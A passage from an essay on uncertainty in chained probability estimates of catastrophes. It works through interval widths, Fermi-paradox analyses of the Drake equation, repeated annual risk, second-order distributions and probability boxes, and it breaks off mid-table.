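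Absolute width matters when the probability is multiplied by a fixed loss. If the catastrophe would cause a loss of 1,000 units, the expected loss is between 0.7 and 118 units in the running example, and between 16 and 1,000 units when each step ranges from 0.5 to 1. Someone deciding how much to spend on prevention faces far more uncertainty in the second case, although its ratio width is smaller.

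Ratio width matters when the analyst compares one risk with another. Suppose a different catastrophe, equally bad, has a well-established probability of 1%. The catastrophe in the running example could be about 14 times less likely or about 12 times more likely, so the estimate doesn't show which is the bigger threat. Ratio width is also the better guide when the probabilities are tiny and the harm would be enormous. A range from one in a million to one in a thousand is only 0.1 percentage points wide, but for an event that would kill 8 billion people, it means between 8,000 and 8 million expected deaths.

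### Which step to narrow

If the analyst can do more research on only one step, and it fixes that step at a single value, the step's ratio width drops out of the product. In the running example, this cuts the total from 161 to 69. The value she finds doesn't affect the ratio, but it does move the range. A value of 0.3 gives a result between 0.073% and 5.0%, and a value of 0.7 gives one between 0.17% and 11.8%.

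Research often moves only one end of a range, by ruling out some low values or some high ones. The table compares these outcomes for one step of the running example.

| Change to one step | Lower end | Upper end | Ratio width | Absolute width (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.073% | 11.8% | 161 | 11.7 |
| Fixed at 0.5 | 0.12% | 8.4% | 69 | 8.3 |
| Lower end raised to 0.5 | 0.12% | 11.8% | 97 | 11.6 |
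| Upper end lowered to 0.5 | 0.073% | 8.4% | 115 | 8.3 |

Raising the lower end from 0.3 to 0.5 reduces the ratio width more than lowering the upper end from 0.7 to 0.5, because it is a larger proportional change. But it hardly changes the absolute width, since almost all of the 11.7 percentage points come from the upper end. Evidence that would lower an upper end is therefore more useful for judging whether the risk could be large, while evidence that would raise a lower end is more useful for judging whether it could be negligible.

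When the steps differ, narrowing the one with the largest ratio width can reduce the total width the most, and that step may not be the one that looks widest in percentage points. Ferdous and colleagues give an example in an event tree, a diagram that traces an accident forward through its possible consequences. A large leak of liquefied petroleum gas happens 68 times per million years. The probability that the gas then ignites is 0.85 to 0.955, and the probability that it explodes after igniting is 0.045 to 0.15. Multiplying the low ends together and the high ends together gives a range of 2.6 to 9.7 explosions per million years.

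Both steps have ranges 10.5 percentage points wide, but the top of the range is 1.12 times the bottom for ignition and 3.33 times the bottom for explosion. Fixing ignition at 0.9 would leave a range of 2.8 to 9.2 explosions per million years, almost as wide as before. Fixing the chance of explosion at 0.1 would leave 5.8 to 6.5. A safety engineer who used percentage points to decide which step to research would see no difference between them.

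Ferdous and colleagues also recalculated this risk assuming that the two steps are perfectly dependent, and got 57.8 to 64.9 explosions per million years. That would mean that at least 85% of leaks explode, which contradicts their upper limit of 15% for the explosion step, because a product of probabilities cannot exceed any of its factors. If the range for explosion already assumes that the gas has ignited, it needs no adjustment for dependence. If it doesn't, the analyst should replace it with one that does.

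Narrowing a single step is rarely enough in a long chain. To bring the running example's ratio width below 10, the analyst would have to fix four of the six steps at exact values, leaving two with a combined ratio width of 5.4, or narrow every step to between about 0.41 and 0.59. Which is easier depends on the evidence she can get, and for some steps there may be none. These calculations also leave out the fact that learning about one step can change what she should believe about the others.

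### A lower end of zero

If any step has a lower end of zero, the lower end of the product is zero too, whatever the other steps are. Changing one step of the running example from 0.3–0.7 to 0–0.7 gives a result of 0 to 11.8%. The upper end is unchanged, but further research on the other five steps can no longer raise the lower end.

The reactor fault tree shows how easily a range can start at zero by accident. With single figures for its inputs, the probability of a runaway reaction was 0.032%. Ferdous and colleagues then replaced the figures with verbal grades, and graded the dump valve and both automatic trips "very low", which on their scale means 0 to 0.05. The protective system fails if the valve fails or if both trips fail, so the lower end of its range was zero. The resulting range for a runaway reaction was 0 to 2.7%, with an upper end about 85 times the original figure.

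The zero came from the scale, and nothing suggests that anyone believed the valve could never fail. Raising the lower end for the valve alone to one in ten thousand would raise the lower end of the result to about 1.4 in 100,000. A blocked pipe, one of the three causes of cooling failure, was also graded "very low", but this did not bring the lower end of the result to zero, because either of the other causes is enough for the cooling to fail. A zero for one step has that effect only when the catastrophe cannot happen without that step.

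An analyst should therefore write zero only if the step could be impossible given her evidence. If she means "very unlikely", she should choose a small positive number and defend it, since the lower end of the whole estimate will be proportional to it.

### Splitting a step

The analyst partly chooses how many steps a chain has, so it matters whether splitting a step changes the result. Suppose she replaces one step of the running example with two, whose ranges are 0.6 to 0.875 and 0.5 to 0.8. Their product runs from 0.3 to 0.7, the same range as the original step, so the final range is still 0.073% to 11.8%.

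People usually consider each part afresh and give it a range that feels cautious, rather than choosing ranges that reproduce the old one. If the analyst gives each part 0.45 to 0.9, their product runs from 0.20 to 0.81, and the final range widens to between 0.049% and 13.6%. The ratio width rises from 161 to 277. Splitting all six steps this way gives a range from 0.007% to 28%, with a ratio width of 4,096, although she has learned nothing new about the catastrophe.

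If she gives each part the familiar 0.3 to 0.7 instead, the final range becomes 0.022% to 8.2%. The ratio width rises to 377 and both ends fall. Yudkowsky's complaint that adding steps with middling probabilities drives an estimate down therefore applies to ranges too. Using a range does not protect her from this error, because even the upper end may fall below the true probability.

An analyst who splits a step into parts can stop the final range from widening by keeping her range for the original step and admitting only combinations that fit all the ranges. If two parts each range from 0.45 to 0.9 and the original step ranges from 0.3 to 0.7, the product of the parts must lie between 0.3 and 0.7. Her credal set is then no longer rectangular, because it excludes the combinations in which both parts are at 0.45 or both are at 0.9. If no combination fits all the ranges, at least one range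 is wrong and she has to revise it.

Splitting helps when the analyst knows the parts well enough. Parts of 0.7 to 0.8 and 0.6 to 0.8 multiply to between 0.42 and 0.64, well inside the original range. Splitting reduces the ratio width only if the ratio widths of the parts multiply to less than 2.33, which means each must be below about 1.53 if they are equal. A range of 0.5 to 0.75 is just narrow enough, but 0.5 to 0.8 is too wide. MacGregor and Armstrong's experiments, which used single numbers, were consistent with this.

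## What the Fermi-paradox analysis showed about products of uncertain numbers

### The Drake equation

Astronomers who look for signs of extraterrestrial life face the same problem as an analyst with a long chain. In 1961 the radio astronomer Frank Drake proposed a formula for N, the number of civilisations in our galaxy that we could detect:

N = R* × f_p × n_e × f_l × f_i × f_c × L.

R* is the number of stars that form each year, f_p is the fraction of stars with planets, and n_e is the number of habitable planets around each of those stars. f_l is the fraction of habitable planets on which life begins, f_i is the fraction of those on which intelligence develops, and f_c is the fraction of intelligent species that become detectable. L is how many years they stay detectable. Astronomers know the first few factors fairly well and can only guess at the rest.

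The Fermi paradox is named after the physicist Enrico Fermi, who asked colleagues at Los Alamos in 1950 where everybody was. With so many stars, even a small chance of a civilisation at each one should produce many civilisations, yet we have seen no sign of any. In *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018) argue that the puzzle comes largely from giving a single value to each factor in the estimate. Published estimates of the number of detectable civilisations in our galaxy run from 0.0003 to 100 million, but researchers have almost always calculated them by multiplying best guesses.

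### A toy model with nine factors

Sandberg and colleagues first illustrate the problem with a made-up example in which nine factors multiply to give the probability that a civilisation arises at a given star. The factors are uncorrelated, and each is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 0.2. The best guess for each is 0.1, so the best guess for the product is one in a billion. At that probability, a galaxy of 100 billion stars would contain 100 civilisations on average, and the chance that it contains none would be about 4 in 10⁴⁴.

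Sandberg, Drexler and Ord then drew a random value for each factor, worked out the chance of an empty galaxy, and repeated this many times. The galaxy came out empty 21.45% of the time.

The average number of civilisations is still 100, but a typical draw gives a much lower number. Half the draws imply fewer than about nine expected civilisations, and about a quarter imply fewer than one. Only 18% imply more than 100, and these account for 87% of the average.

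Multiplying the ends of the ranges gives a probability of 0 to 0.2⁹ for each star, or 0 to 51,200 expected civilisations in the galaxy. The chance of an empty galaxy could then be anything from practically 0 to 1. The figure of 21% therefore depends on assuming that all values between 0 and 0.2 are equally likely and that the factors are uncorrelated. An analyst who cannot defend those assumptions can conclude only that the expected number of civilisations lies between 0 and 51,200.

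### Two estimates with realistic factors

For their first full estimate, Sandberg and colleagues collected earlier authors' published values for each factor. They picked one value per factor at random and multiplied them, so one author's figure for the origin of life might be combined with another's for longevity. Repeating this gave a distribution for N with a mean of 53 million and a median of 100. The probability that N is below 1 was 30%, which they treat as the chance that we are alone in the galaxy. This is an approximation, because N is an expected number and a galaxy with an N of 1 still has a 37% chance of being empty, but over the whole distribution it changes the result by only about 1%.

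This distribution measures how much the authors disagreed, as the spread of a panel's answers does. It is too narrow if they were all too confident about the same factor. Sandberg and colleagues therefore based the distributions in their second estimate on their own reading of the science. They treated every order of magnitude within a range as equally likely, for example from 100 years to 10 billion years for L and from 0.001 to 1 for f_i.

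"Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" treats f_l, the fraction of habitable planets on which life begins, differently from the other factors. It starts from the expected number of times life begins on such a planet, which is the rate at which life begins per unit of volume and time, multiplied by the volume of suitable chemical mixture and the time available. The volume alone is uncertain by at least 20 orders of magnitude. The rate is far more uncertain, because the time needed to assemble a large molecule by chance grows exponentially with its size. The paper gives the expected number a median of 1 and a standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude.

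The resulting distribution for N has a mean of 27 million and a median of 0.32. It gives a 52% probability that we are alone in the galaxy and a 38% probability that we are alone in the observable universe, defined as N below 10⁻¹⁰. Lumina, which makes the modelling software Analytica, rebuilt the model and found that setting every factor to its median gives an N of about 2,000. Anyone who multiplied those medians would therefore rule out an empty galaxy.

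Sandberg and colleagues then accounted for our failure to detect anyone. Finding no civilisation among 1,000 nearby stars raises the probability that we are alone in the galaxy only from 52% to 53%. If they assume that civilisations tend to settle the galaxy, the absence of settlers here raises it to 99.6%. In each case they tested, the evidence lowers the estimate of f_l, the most uncertain factor, far more than the estimate of L. They conclude that the silence is mostly evidence that life is rare, and only weak evidence that civilisations like ours soon die out.

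### Criticism of the estimates

The second estimate depends heavily on f_l, as Sandberg and colleagues acknowledge. Even when they set every other factor to the most optimistic published value, the chance that we are alone in the galaxy is 41%. Lumina calls the range for f_l implausibly wide. With f_l fixed at 16%, Lumina's model still gives a 17% chance that we are alone, and with a modest spread around a similarly low value, the chance is 23%.

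The claim about the observable universe is less robust. The smallest N that the other six distributions allow is 0.00001, so with f_l fixed at 16%, N stays far above 10⁻¹⁰.

The shape of f_l also biases it towards low values, because a fraction cannot exceed 1 but can be arbitrarily small. If the expected number of origins of life per planet is a trillion times higher than the median, f_l only rises to 1, but if it is a trillion times lower, life is almost absent from the galaxy. Greater uncertainty about the chemistry therefore makes an empty galaxy more likely, even when some of that uncertainty comes from additional ways in which life could start. Defenders of the estimate can fairly reply that fractions behave this way, and that there is a paradox only if someone can show that none of the factors is tiny. But this reply supports the claim that an empty galaxy would not be surprising much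 better than it supports the figure of 52%.

Others have had trouble reproducing the exact figures. For the galaxy, Lumina got 48% instead of 52%. Baak and Snoek (2026), in *Implications of the Pessimistic Lower Limit on the Drake Equation*, also got 48%, and they got 26% instead of 38% for the observable universe. The cause is probably a difference in units. Sandberg and colleagues describe a standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude, which gives about 52% for the galaxy. Lumina used 50 units of natural logarithm, or about 22 orders of magnitude, which gives 48% for the galaxy and about 27% for the observable universe. Baak and Snoek's results also fit the narrower width.

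Baak and Snoek's main objection is that the estimate ignores our own existence. Sandberg and colleagues follow the physicist Brandon Carter, who argued that we can learn little from life on Earth about how easily life begins, because we could only find ourselves on a planet where it did. Baak and Snoek side with a critic of Carter, Daniel Whitmire. He argues that life on Earth is evidence that life begins easily, just as a run of heads is evidence that a coin has two heads even after the tosses are over. Baak and Snoek therefore exclude values of N so low that no civilisation would be likely to arise anywhere in the observable universe. This lowers the chance that we are alone in the universe from 26% to 2.4%, and in the galaxy from 48% to 32%. They accept that Whitmire's argument is disputed, and even if he is right, we are still quite likely to be alone in the galaxy.

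Spahn and Teufl (2026) write in *Revisiting the Fermi Paradox* that the paradox is still widely regarded as unresolved. They object to the Drake equation itself, because it ignores how far away the civilisations are and how briefly we have been listening. They simulated the history of life on the planets near enough for us to detect, and calculated the chance that a signal would have reached us in the roughly 65 years we have been able to receive one. Across a wide range of assumptions, the median chance was below 42%. It was below 6% when they assumed that life elsewhere typically takes as long to become detectable as it did on Earth. Their model is quite different, but it also implies that silence should not surprise us much.

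### Correlated factors

Sandberg and colleagues treat the seven factors as uncorrelated. In a footnote, they credit Verendel and Häggström's *Fermi's paradox, extraterrestrial life and the future of humanity* (2015) with showing that enough correlation would affect the "Great Filter" argument. According to that argument, the lack of any sign of alien civilisations suggests that some step between lifeless matter and a civilisation that spreads through space is extremely unlikely, and that step may still lie ahead of us.

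They checked two physical causes of correlation, panspermia (the spread of life from one star system to another) and gamma-ray bursts (which could sterilise many planets at once), and found that both had modest effects. In his blog post *The Drake equation and correlations*, Sandberg simulates panspermia and finds that civilisations cluster together, and that the typical distance to the nearest neighbour can be less than half what it would be if they were scattered at random. He concludes that no natural process seems to produce very strong correlations.

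These are correlations between events, such as life appearing on neighbouring planets. The estimates can also be correlated, because someone who is too optimistic about the origin of life may be too optimistic about the evolution of intelligence. If all nine factors in the toy model had the same unknown value between 0 and 0.2, the average number of civilisations would rise from 100 to 5,120, because high values would multiply other high values. The chance of an empty galaxy would also rise, from 21% to 28%, because low values would coincide.

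### One trial and many

Putting distributions on the steps of a single catastrophe doesn't lower its probability, although doing the same for the Fermi paradox made a crowded galaxy less certain. When the errors in the factors are unrelated, the mean of their product equals the product of their means. The means of the seven distributions in the second estimate multiply to about 28 million, close to the mean of 27 million that Sandberg and colleagues found by simulation. A commenter in the online discussion *dissolving the fermi paradox and what reflection it provides* makes the same point. If the best guesses are means, they give the right expected number of civilisations but the wrong probability that the number is zero.

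For a single event, the probability to bet on is the mean of the distribution. If an analyst thinks the probability of an accident is equally likely to be 1% or 3%, the chance she should bet on is 0.5 × 1% + 0.5 × 3%, or 2%. Howard (1988), in *Uncertainty about Probability*, argues that consistency requires this whenever someone is unsure of a probability and has no further information. In the running example, if each of the six steps has a distribution with a mean of 0.5 and the errors are unrelated, the probability of the catastrophe is still 1.6%, the product of the best guesses.

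She can still go wrong by reporting the median of the simulated products. Products of uncertain numbers tend to have a few large values that pull the mean above the median. If every value between 0.3 and 0.7 is equally likely for each step of the running example, the median product is about 1.3%, which is below the mean. The gap is much larger when the factors are more uncertain. For the number of civilisations, the median was 0.32 and the mean was 27 million.

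In the toy model, the probability of a civilisation at any one star is one in a billion, whether we use best guesses or distributions. The two methods give different results only for the galaxy's 100 billion stars taken together, because the same nine unknown values apply to every star. If we found a civilisation at one star, the probability at the next would rise from 1 in a billion to about 13 in a billion, since the discovery would suggest that the factors are high. Howard makes a similar point about nuclear power plants. When one plant in a group fails, the probability we should give to a second failure can rise considerably.

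Slate Star Codex's *SSC Journal Club*, a blog review of the analysis, gives a simple illustration. Suppose God tossed a coin and made 10 billion alien civilisations if it landed heads, and none if it landed tails. The expected number is 5 billion, but finding none would not be paradoxical.

A multi-step estimate of whether a catastrophe happens before a given date is about one trial, so uncertainty about the steps is no reason to lower the estimate. This also applies to loss of control over AI, which analysts have estimated with the same method.

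### Risk repeated every year

The lesson of the Fermi-paradox analysis applies when an analyst converts an annual risk into a risk over a century. Every year shares the same unknown annual risk, just as every star shares the same unknown chance of producing a civilization.

Suppose the annual risk of a catastrophe is equally likely to be 0.1% or 1.9%. The risk for next year is the mean, 1%. If the annual risk were known to be 1%, the chance of getting through 100 years without a catastrophe would be 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%. But the chance is 90% at 0.1% a year and 15% at 1.9%, which average to 53%. The chance of a catastrophe within the century is therefore 47%, rather than the 63% implied by a known 1% risk. The table shows how this gap grows over time.

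| Years | Chance of no catastrophe, known 1% | Chance of no catastrophe, 0.1% or 1.9% | Annual risk after that many safe years, 0.1% or 1.9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.0% | 99.0% | 0.99% |
| 10 | 90.4% | 90.8% | 0.92% |
| 50 | 60.5% | 66.7% | 0.62% |
| 100 | 36.6% | 52.6% | 0.35% |
| 500 | 0.7% | 30.3% | 0.10% |

Over ten years the uncertainty hardly matters, but over 500 years it changes the answer from near-certain catastrophe to about a one in three chance of escaping it. This happens because each safe year is evidence that the risk is 0.1%. After a safe century, the expected annual risk has fallen by about two thirds, as the last column shows.

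This matters for forecasts of nuclear war. If experts put the risk for next year at 1%, applying that risk independently to every year gives a 63% chance of war over a century. That calculation assumes that the experts know the long-run rate exactly and would still say 1% after 99 years of peace. An exchangeable model also treats the order of peaceful and warlike years as irrelevant, but it allows the rate to be unknown, so forecasts change with experience.

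In one simple exchangeable model, the risk is 1 in 100 in the first year, 1 in 101 in the second if the first was peaceful, 1 in 102 in the third, and so on. The chance of a century without war is

99/100 × 100/101 × 101/102 × … × 198/199 = 99/199,

because every other number cancels. This comes to about 50%, compared with 37% for the biased coin. The same reasoning works in reverse. If an expert gives a 50% chance of war within a century, a constant risk would have to be 0.7% a year. In a model of this kind, the risk for next year would be about 1%, because the expert expects it to fall if peace lasts.

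Exchangeable models assume that the underlying rate stays the same. If an arms race or a new technology raises the risk, a long peace under the old conditions is weaker evidence about the new ones, and the century figure could be higher than either model gives. For catastrophes that would leave no survivors, Carter's argument would suggest that our survival so far tells us little. The 53% figure doesn't depend on whether that argument is right, because it is the average of two survival chances calculated in advance, without using any evidence from the safe years.

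If the analyst knows only that the annual risk is between 0.1% and 1.9%, the risk over a century is between 9.5% and 85%. That range includes both the 63% from a constant 1% annual risk and the 47% from an uncertain rate, so she needs a probability distribution for the annual risk to choose between them.

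## Choosing between ranges and probability distributions for the steps

### Two answers for the running example

Multiplying the ends of the six ranges in the running example gave 0.073% to 11.8%. An analyst gets a much narrower range if she puts a second-order distribution on each step and assumes that her errors on different steps are unrelated. Suppose each distribution is uniform, so that every value between 0.3 and 0.7 is equally likely. Each step then has a mean of 0.5, and the product has a mean of 1.6%. The middle 90% of the product's distribution runs from roughly 0.5% to 3.5%, so the top is about 7 times the bottom, compared with 161 times for the multiplied ends.

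She can find that middle 90% without a simulation by using a lognormal approximation, which adds the logarithms of the step probabilities. The natural logarithm of each step's probability has a mean of −0.721 and a standard deviation of 0.240. Over six unrelated steps, the means add up to −4.33. The variances also add, so the standard deviation is 0.240 × √6, or 0.589. The sum roughly follows a bell curve, which has 90% of its probability within 1.645 standard deviations of the mean, or −4.33 ± 0.97 here. Converting those limits back from logarithms gives 0.5% and 3.5%.

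A log-uniform distribution gives equal probability to intervals whose endpoints have the same ratio, so a value between 0.3 and 0.46 is as likely as one between 0.46 and 0.7. With this distribution, each step has a mean of 0.472, the product has a mean of 1.1%, and the middle 90% of the product's distribution runs from about 0.35% to 2.5%.

The logarithm of the ratio between the high and low ends of the combined range grows in proportion to the number of steps when the analyst multiplies all the low ends together and all the high ends together, but with the square root of that number when she uses independent distributions. The table uses a uniform distribution between 0.3 and 0.7 for every step.

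| Steps | Ratio width, ends multiplied | Ratio width, middle 90% of the distribution |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 12.7 | 3.9 |
| 6 | 161 | 6.9 |
| 12 | 26,000 | 15 |
| 24 | 680 million | 48 |

The difference arises because a result near 11.8% requires every step to be near 0.7. The chance that all six lie in the top quarter of their ranges, above 0.6, is 1 in 4,096. In most draws some steps are high and others low, so they partly cancel. The product exceeds 5% in only about 1% of draws.

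Ecologists have seen the same effect in simulations of whether an animal population will collapse. *Interval Monte Carlo as an Alternative to Second-Order Sampling for Estimating Ecological Risk* compares drawing the uncertain inputs at random with carrying them through the simulation as ranges. Random draws can understate the upper bound on the risk when there are many inputs.

When the analyst moves from ranges to distributions, her answer narrows because she assumes that each distribution has a particular shape and that the errors are unrelated, not because she has learned anything new about the catastrophe. If the same optimism affects all six steps, most of the narrowing disappears. A simulation can allow for this only if she specifies how closely the errors are linked.

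### How much the shape matters

In the running example, switching from a uniform to a log-uniform distribution lowers the mean from 1.6% to 1.1%, a difference that would change few decisions. The shape matters far more when a step's probability could be almost anything. On a range of 0.001 to 1, the uniform distribution has a mean of 0.5 and the log-uniform a mean of 0.14. The uniform distribution puts 90% of its probability above 0.1, while the log-uniform puts only a third there.

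If one of the six steps in the running example had this wide range and the others had a mean of 0.5, the product would have a mean of 1.6% with the uniform shape and 0.45% with the log-uniform. If all six steps had this range, the means would be 1.6% and 0.0009%, so the choice of shape would change the mean by a factor of about 1,700.

The usual defence of the uniform distribution goes back to Laplace, who held that someone with no reason to favour any value should treat them all as equally likely. Jaynes and others later generalised this into the maximum entropy rule, which selects the distribution that adds the least information to what the analyst knows. If she knows only the two ends of a range, the rule selects the uniform distribution.

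But the result depends on which quantity she applies the rule to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Chandler's argument that a uniform distribution over a quantity X is not uniform over 1/X, even though the two describe the same thing. Climate scientists face this choice with ice in clouds, which they can describe by how long it stays up or how fast it falls. An analyst faces it when she thinks of a step as a "one in N" chance. A probability of 0.3 to 0.7 means an N between 1.4 and 3.3. If she treats every N in that range as equally likely, the step has a mean probability of 0.445 and the six-step product has a mean of 0.77%, half the figure from uniform probabilities. For a step between 0.001 and 1, the same method gives a mean of 0.7%, compared with 50% and 14% for the other two shapes.

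If a defender of the rule knows the order of magnitude of a step, she can reasonably say that her choice of quantity reflects something she knows. Otherwise, all three shapes are guesses.

### Ignorance and variability

Ferson and Ginzburg (1996), in *Different methods are needed to propagate ignorance and variability*, distinguish two kinds of uncertainty. Variability comes from real differences between cases, such as how much water different people drink, and ignorance comes from not knowing enough. Ferson and Ginzburg accept that analysts should treat the two separately, but argue that simulations with second-order distributions often need unjustifiable assumptions.

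In *What Monte Carlo Methods Cannot Do*, Ferson (1996) reports asking an online mailing list for risk analysts what can be said about the product of two quantities when one lies between 0.2 and 0.4, the other lies between 0.3 and 0.5, and nothing else is known about either. About two thirds of the 55 people who replied multiplied the two lower limits and the two upper limits, which gives a range of 0.06 to 0.2. Almost a third proposed a probabilistic method, and most of those described drawing values at random from uniform distributions. This gives the same limits but makes values near the middle much likelier than values near the ends. For example, products above 0.18, the top seventh of the range, get less than 3% of the probability. Ferson objects that nothing in the problem supports treating the high values as unlikely, since the product could be 0.2 every time.

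Ferson says his objection presumes a frequentist view, on which a probability is how often something happens over many repetitions. On this view, a distribution that gives high values too little probability is a false claim about the world, and it could leave people exposed to more of a poison than the regulator intended. He acknowledges that most theorists have abandoned this view and treat probability as a measure of someone's uncertainty. He defends the frequentist view for public health, arguing that a regulator should not mix an analyst's beliefs with evidence. He also allows that a uniform distribution may be reasonable for representing a single unknown number.

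Ferson's argument applies less directly to chained estimates than to pollution, because a catastrophe that can happen only once has no frequency for the analyst to get wrong. Choosing the shape of the distribution is still a problem, though. A reader told that there is a 1% chance that the risk exceeds 5% will reasonably assume that evidence supports the 1%, when it comes mostly from a convention for choosing a shape without evidence.

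### Probability of frequency

Engineers who assess nuclear reactors often use probability to mean both the result of repeated trials and a person's state of knowledge. *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (Kaplan and Garrick, 1981) calls the first "frequency" and the second "probability". The chance of heads on the next toss of a coin is a single number, while the answer to what share of 10,000 tosses will be heads is a probability curve over the possible shares. The curve's mean is the chance of heads on one toss, but the curve cannot be worked out from that number alone.

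Kaplan and Garrick apply this to accidents by imagining that we take the same course of action many times and record how often each accident happens. That frequency has a definite but unknown value, so the analyst puts a probability curve on it. She can then say, for example, that she is 90% confident that the frequency is below some level. Kaplan and Garrick developed the method partly because critics of the 1975 Reactor Safety Study, a large American assessment of nuclear accidents, had complained about the uncertainty in its results. They reject the idea that analysts need plenty of data before using probability, and think that people with the same evidence must reach the same curve. Kaplan's *On the Method of Discrete Probability Distributions in Risk and Reliability Calculations* (1981) goes further by recommending that analysts replace uncertain numbers with distributions throughout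 a calculation.

This method suits reactors because there are many of them and they run for years. For a nuclear war or a loss of control over AI, the analyst has to imagine rerunning the century and decide what to hold fixed. If she holds everything fixed, every rerun has the same outcome and the frequency is either 0 or 1, but if she fixes only a few broad conditions, it could be 0.5.

Pearl (2013), in *Do We Need Higher-Order Probabilities and, If So, What Do They Mean?*, describes the same problem with a coin. If we model the physics in enough detail and know how the coin left the hand, the outcome is nearly certain, so the probability of heads is close to 0 or 1. It is near 0.5 only when we leave out those details. The range an analyst gives for a step of a catastrophe therefore depends partly on how much detail they imagine learning, and two careful analysts could give different ranges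 without disagreeing about any fact.

### One event needs only the mean

Many Bayesians agree with Howard that the probability to bet on for a single event is the mean of the second-order distribution, and they conclude that the rest of the distribution adds nothing. Kyburg (2013) gives the proof in *Higher Order Probabilities*. If someone's probability for the event differed from that mean, a bettor could offer her a set of bets that she would accept and that would lose her money whatever happened. When she chooses between acts, she averages their consequences over the events and over the probabilities she considers possible. The order doesn't matter, so she can merge the two levels into one ordinary distribution.

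Kyburg imagines an even-money bet that the tenth roll of a possibly loaded die will be a two. Whether the bet pays depends on that one roll, and the die's long-run frequency of twos matters only as evidence about it. Pearl says that you cannot tell from any single bet whether a person holds one probability or a distribution with the same mean. In the running example, the middle 90% of the distribution runs from 0.5% to 3.5%, and this spread therefore has no effect on a bet about whether the catastrophe will happen.

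This is right for someone who already has a distribution and maximises expected utility, but it does not tell her which distribution to have. *Interval-Based Decisions for Reasoning Systems* (2013) asks why someone who is uncertain about a probability should be certain about the probability of that probability. A small error in the second can change a decision, just as a small error in the first can. Suppose the catastrophe would cost 100 units and a safeguard costing 1.3 would prevent it. She should buy the safeguard under the uniform distribution, which gives an expected loss of 1.56, but not under the log-uniform, which gives 1.1.

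Dorr (2023), in *Does non-measurability favour imprecision?*, doubts that defenders of ranges agree on what it means to hold one, and describes a case in which ranges seem to respond badly to evidence. God tosses a fair coin to decide which of two spinners to give you. Each has a lamp that lights when the pointer stops on a white point. On the ordinary spinner, a third of the circle is white. On the other, the white points form a set so irregular that mathematicians cannot assign it a size, so some philosophers give the probability of the lamp lighting a range of 0 to 1. You spin thirty times and the lamp lights ten times. Dorr thinks it is obvious that you should now be more confident that you have the ordinary spinner.

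If the joint probability of the thirty results on the irregular spinner also ranges from 0 to 1, updating every distribution in the credal set reduces the lower probability of the ordinary spinner from 50% to about 5 in a billion. Someone who assumed that the irregular spinner had a fixed chance of lighting, with every value equally likely, would become 83% confident of having the ordinary one. The drop occurs because the credal set allows any pattern over the thirty spins. If the irregular spinner had a fixed but completely unknown chance of lighting, the lower probability would stay at 50%. Few analysts claim to know as little as this case assumes, so I would not count it heavily against a range of 0.3 to 0.7.

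### What the spread is still good for

The spread of a distribution matters when the analyst can learn something before she acts. Suppose the safeguard in the running example costs 1.5 units. The expected loss without it is 1.56, so she should buy it. But she could first pay for research that would reveal the exact probability of one step. If that probability turned out to be below 0.48, the expected loss would be less than 1.5 and she would do without the safeguard. With a uniform distribution, this happens 45% of the time and saves her an average of 0.28 units when it does, so the research is worth up to 0.13 units. If she were already sure that the step's probability was 0.5, the research would be worth nothing, although the probability of catastrophe would still be 1.6%. With only a strict range for that step, she would know that the research might save her up to 0.56 units, but not how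 likely any saving was.

The spread also shows how far new evidence would move an estimate, a property philosophers call resilience. Pearl thinks this is what people mean when they say they are unsure of a probability. In his example, a coin from a dishonest gambler's basement has an 80% chance of being fair, a 10% chance of landing heads 60% of the time, and a 10% chance of landing heads 40% of the time. The probability of heads is 0.5, the same as for a fair coin, but a confession from the gambler would change it.

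Pearl also discusses a patient who has a 10% chance of stomach cancer, based only on how common it is among people referred to the clinic. A specialist may want to ask more questions before deciding on an invasive examination. After asking them, the specialist may go ahead even though the figure is still 10%, because further questions would no longer change it much. If a patient refuses to answer any questions, the specialist can be sure that further questioning won't change the 10%, but that is no reason to be more confident in the figure. Confidence should depend on how many different conditions could lie behind the estimate, whether or not anyone is about to find out which one applies. In the same way, a catastrophe estimate does not become more reliable because nobody can do further research on it.

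Someone may also simply dislike unknown odds. The economists Peter Klibanoff, Massimo Marinacci and Sujoy Mukerji proposed a rule for this in 2005, known as smooth ambiguity aversion. For each probability that she considers possible, the decision maker works out the expected utility of an act. She then applies a function φ that counts bad values more heavily, and averages the results using her second-order distribution. Written out, she chooses the act with the highest value of

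Σ μ(p) × φ(expected utility of the act under p),

where μ(p) is the weight she gives to the probability p. If φ is a straight line, this is ordinary expected utility and only the mean matters. The more sharply φ bends, the closer the rule comes to maxmin expected utility over the values that she thinks possible. Kyburg's merging of the two levels no longer works, because φ comes between the two averages.

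In the running example, let φ turn an expected loss of L units into −L². With uniform distributions, the analyst would pay up to 1.83 units under the smooth rule for a safeguard that prevents the 100-unit loss. An expected-utility maximiser would pay up to 1.56, and someone following maxmin expected utility would pay up to 11.8. The smooth rule's figure is close to the expected-utility one because the unrelated distributions make high values so unlikely. The smooth rule requires her to choose a shape for φ as well as for the distributions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a rule giving more weight to resilient probabilities would depart from orthodox theory as much as ranges do, and the same is true of the smooth rule.

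### Probability boxes

Analysts often know more than the two ends of a range but less than a whole distribution. A probability box represents this partial knowledge by putting limits on the cumulative distribution, which gives the probability that the quantity is x or less for each value x. *Whereof one cannot speak*, by Ferson, Ginzburg and Akçakaya, derives these limits for various kinds of partial knowledge. If the analyst knows only the ends, the limits are 0 and 1 everywhere between them, so the box is equivalent to the strict range, and anything else she knows makes it narrower.

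Suppose she also knows the mean. For a value x below the mean, the largest possible probability of being at or below x is

(maximum − mean) / (maximum − x).

If a step's range and mean are fixed, the chance that its probability is at or below some value x, where x is less than the mean, is highest when the distribution has as much weight as possible at x and the rest at the maximum. Weight at the maximum raises the mean the most, so less of it is needed to balance the weight at x. For a step between 0.3 and 0.7 with a mean of 0.5, the chance that its probability is 0.4 or lower is therefore at most 0.2/0.3, or two thirds. The uniform distribution gives a quarter.

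If the analyst knows the median instead, the multiplication is easy to do by hand. For two steps of the running example, suppose she thinks each probability is as likely to be below 0.5 as above it, but specifies nothing more about the shape of the distribution. Each probability then has a 50% chance of lying between 0.3 and 0.5 and a 50% chance of lying between 0.5 and 0.7. If her errors on the two steps are independent, there are four equally likely combinations.

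| First step | Second step | Chance | Range for the product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3–0.5 | 0.3–0.5 | 25% | 0.09–0.25 |
| 0.3–0.5 | 0.5–0.7 | 25% | 0.15–0.35 |
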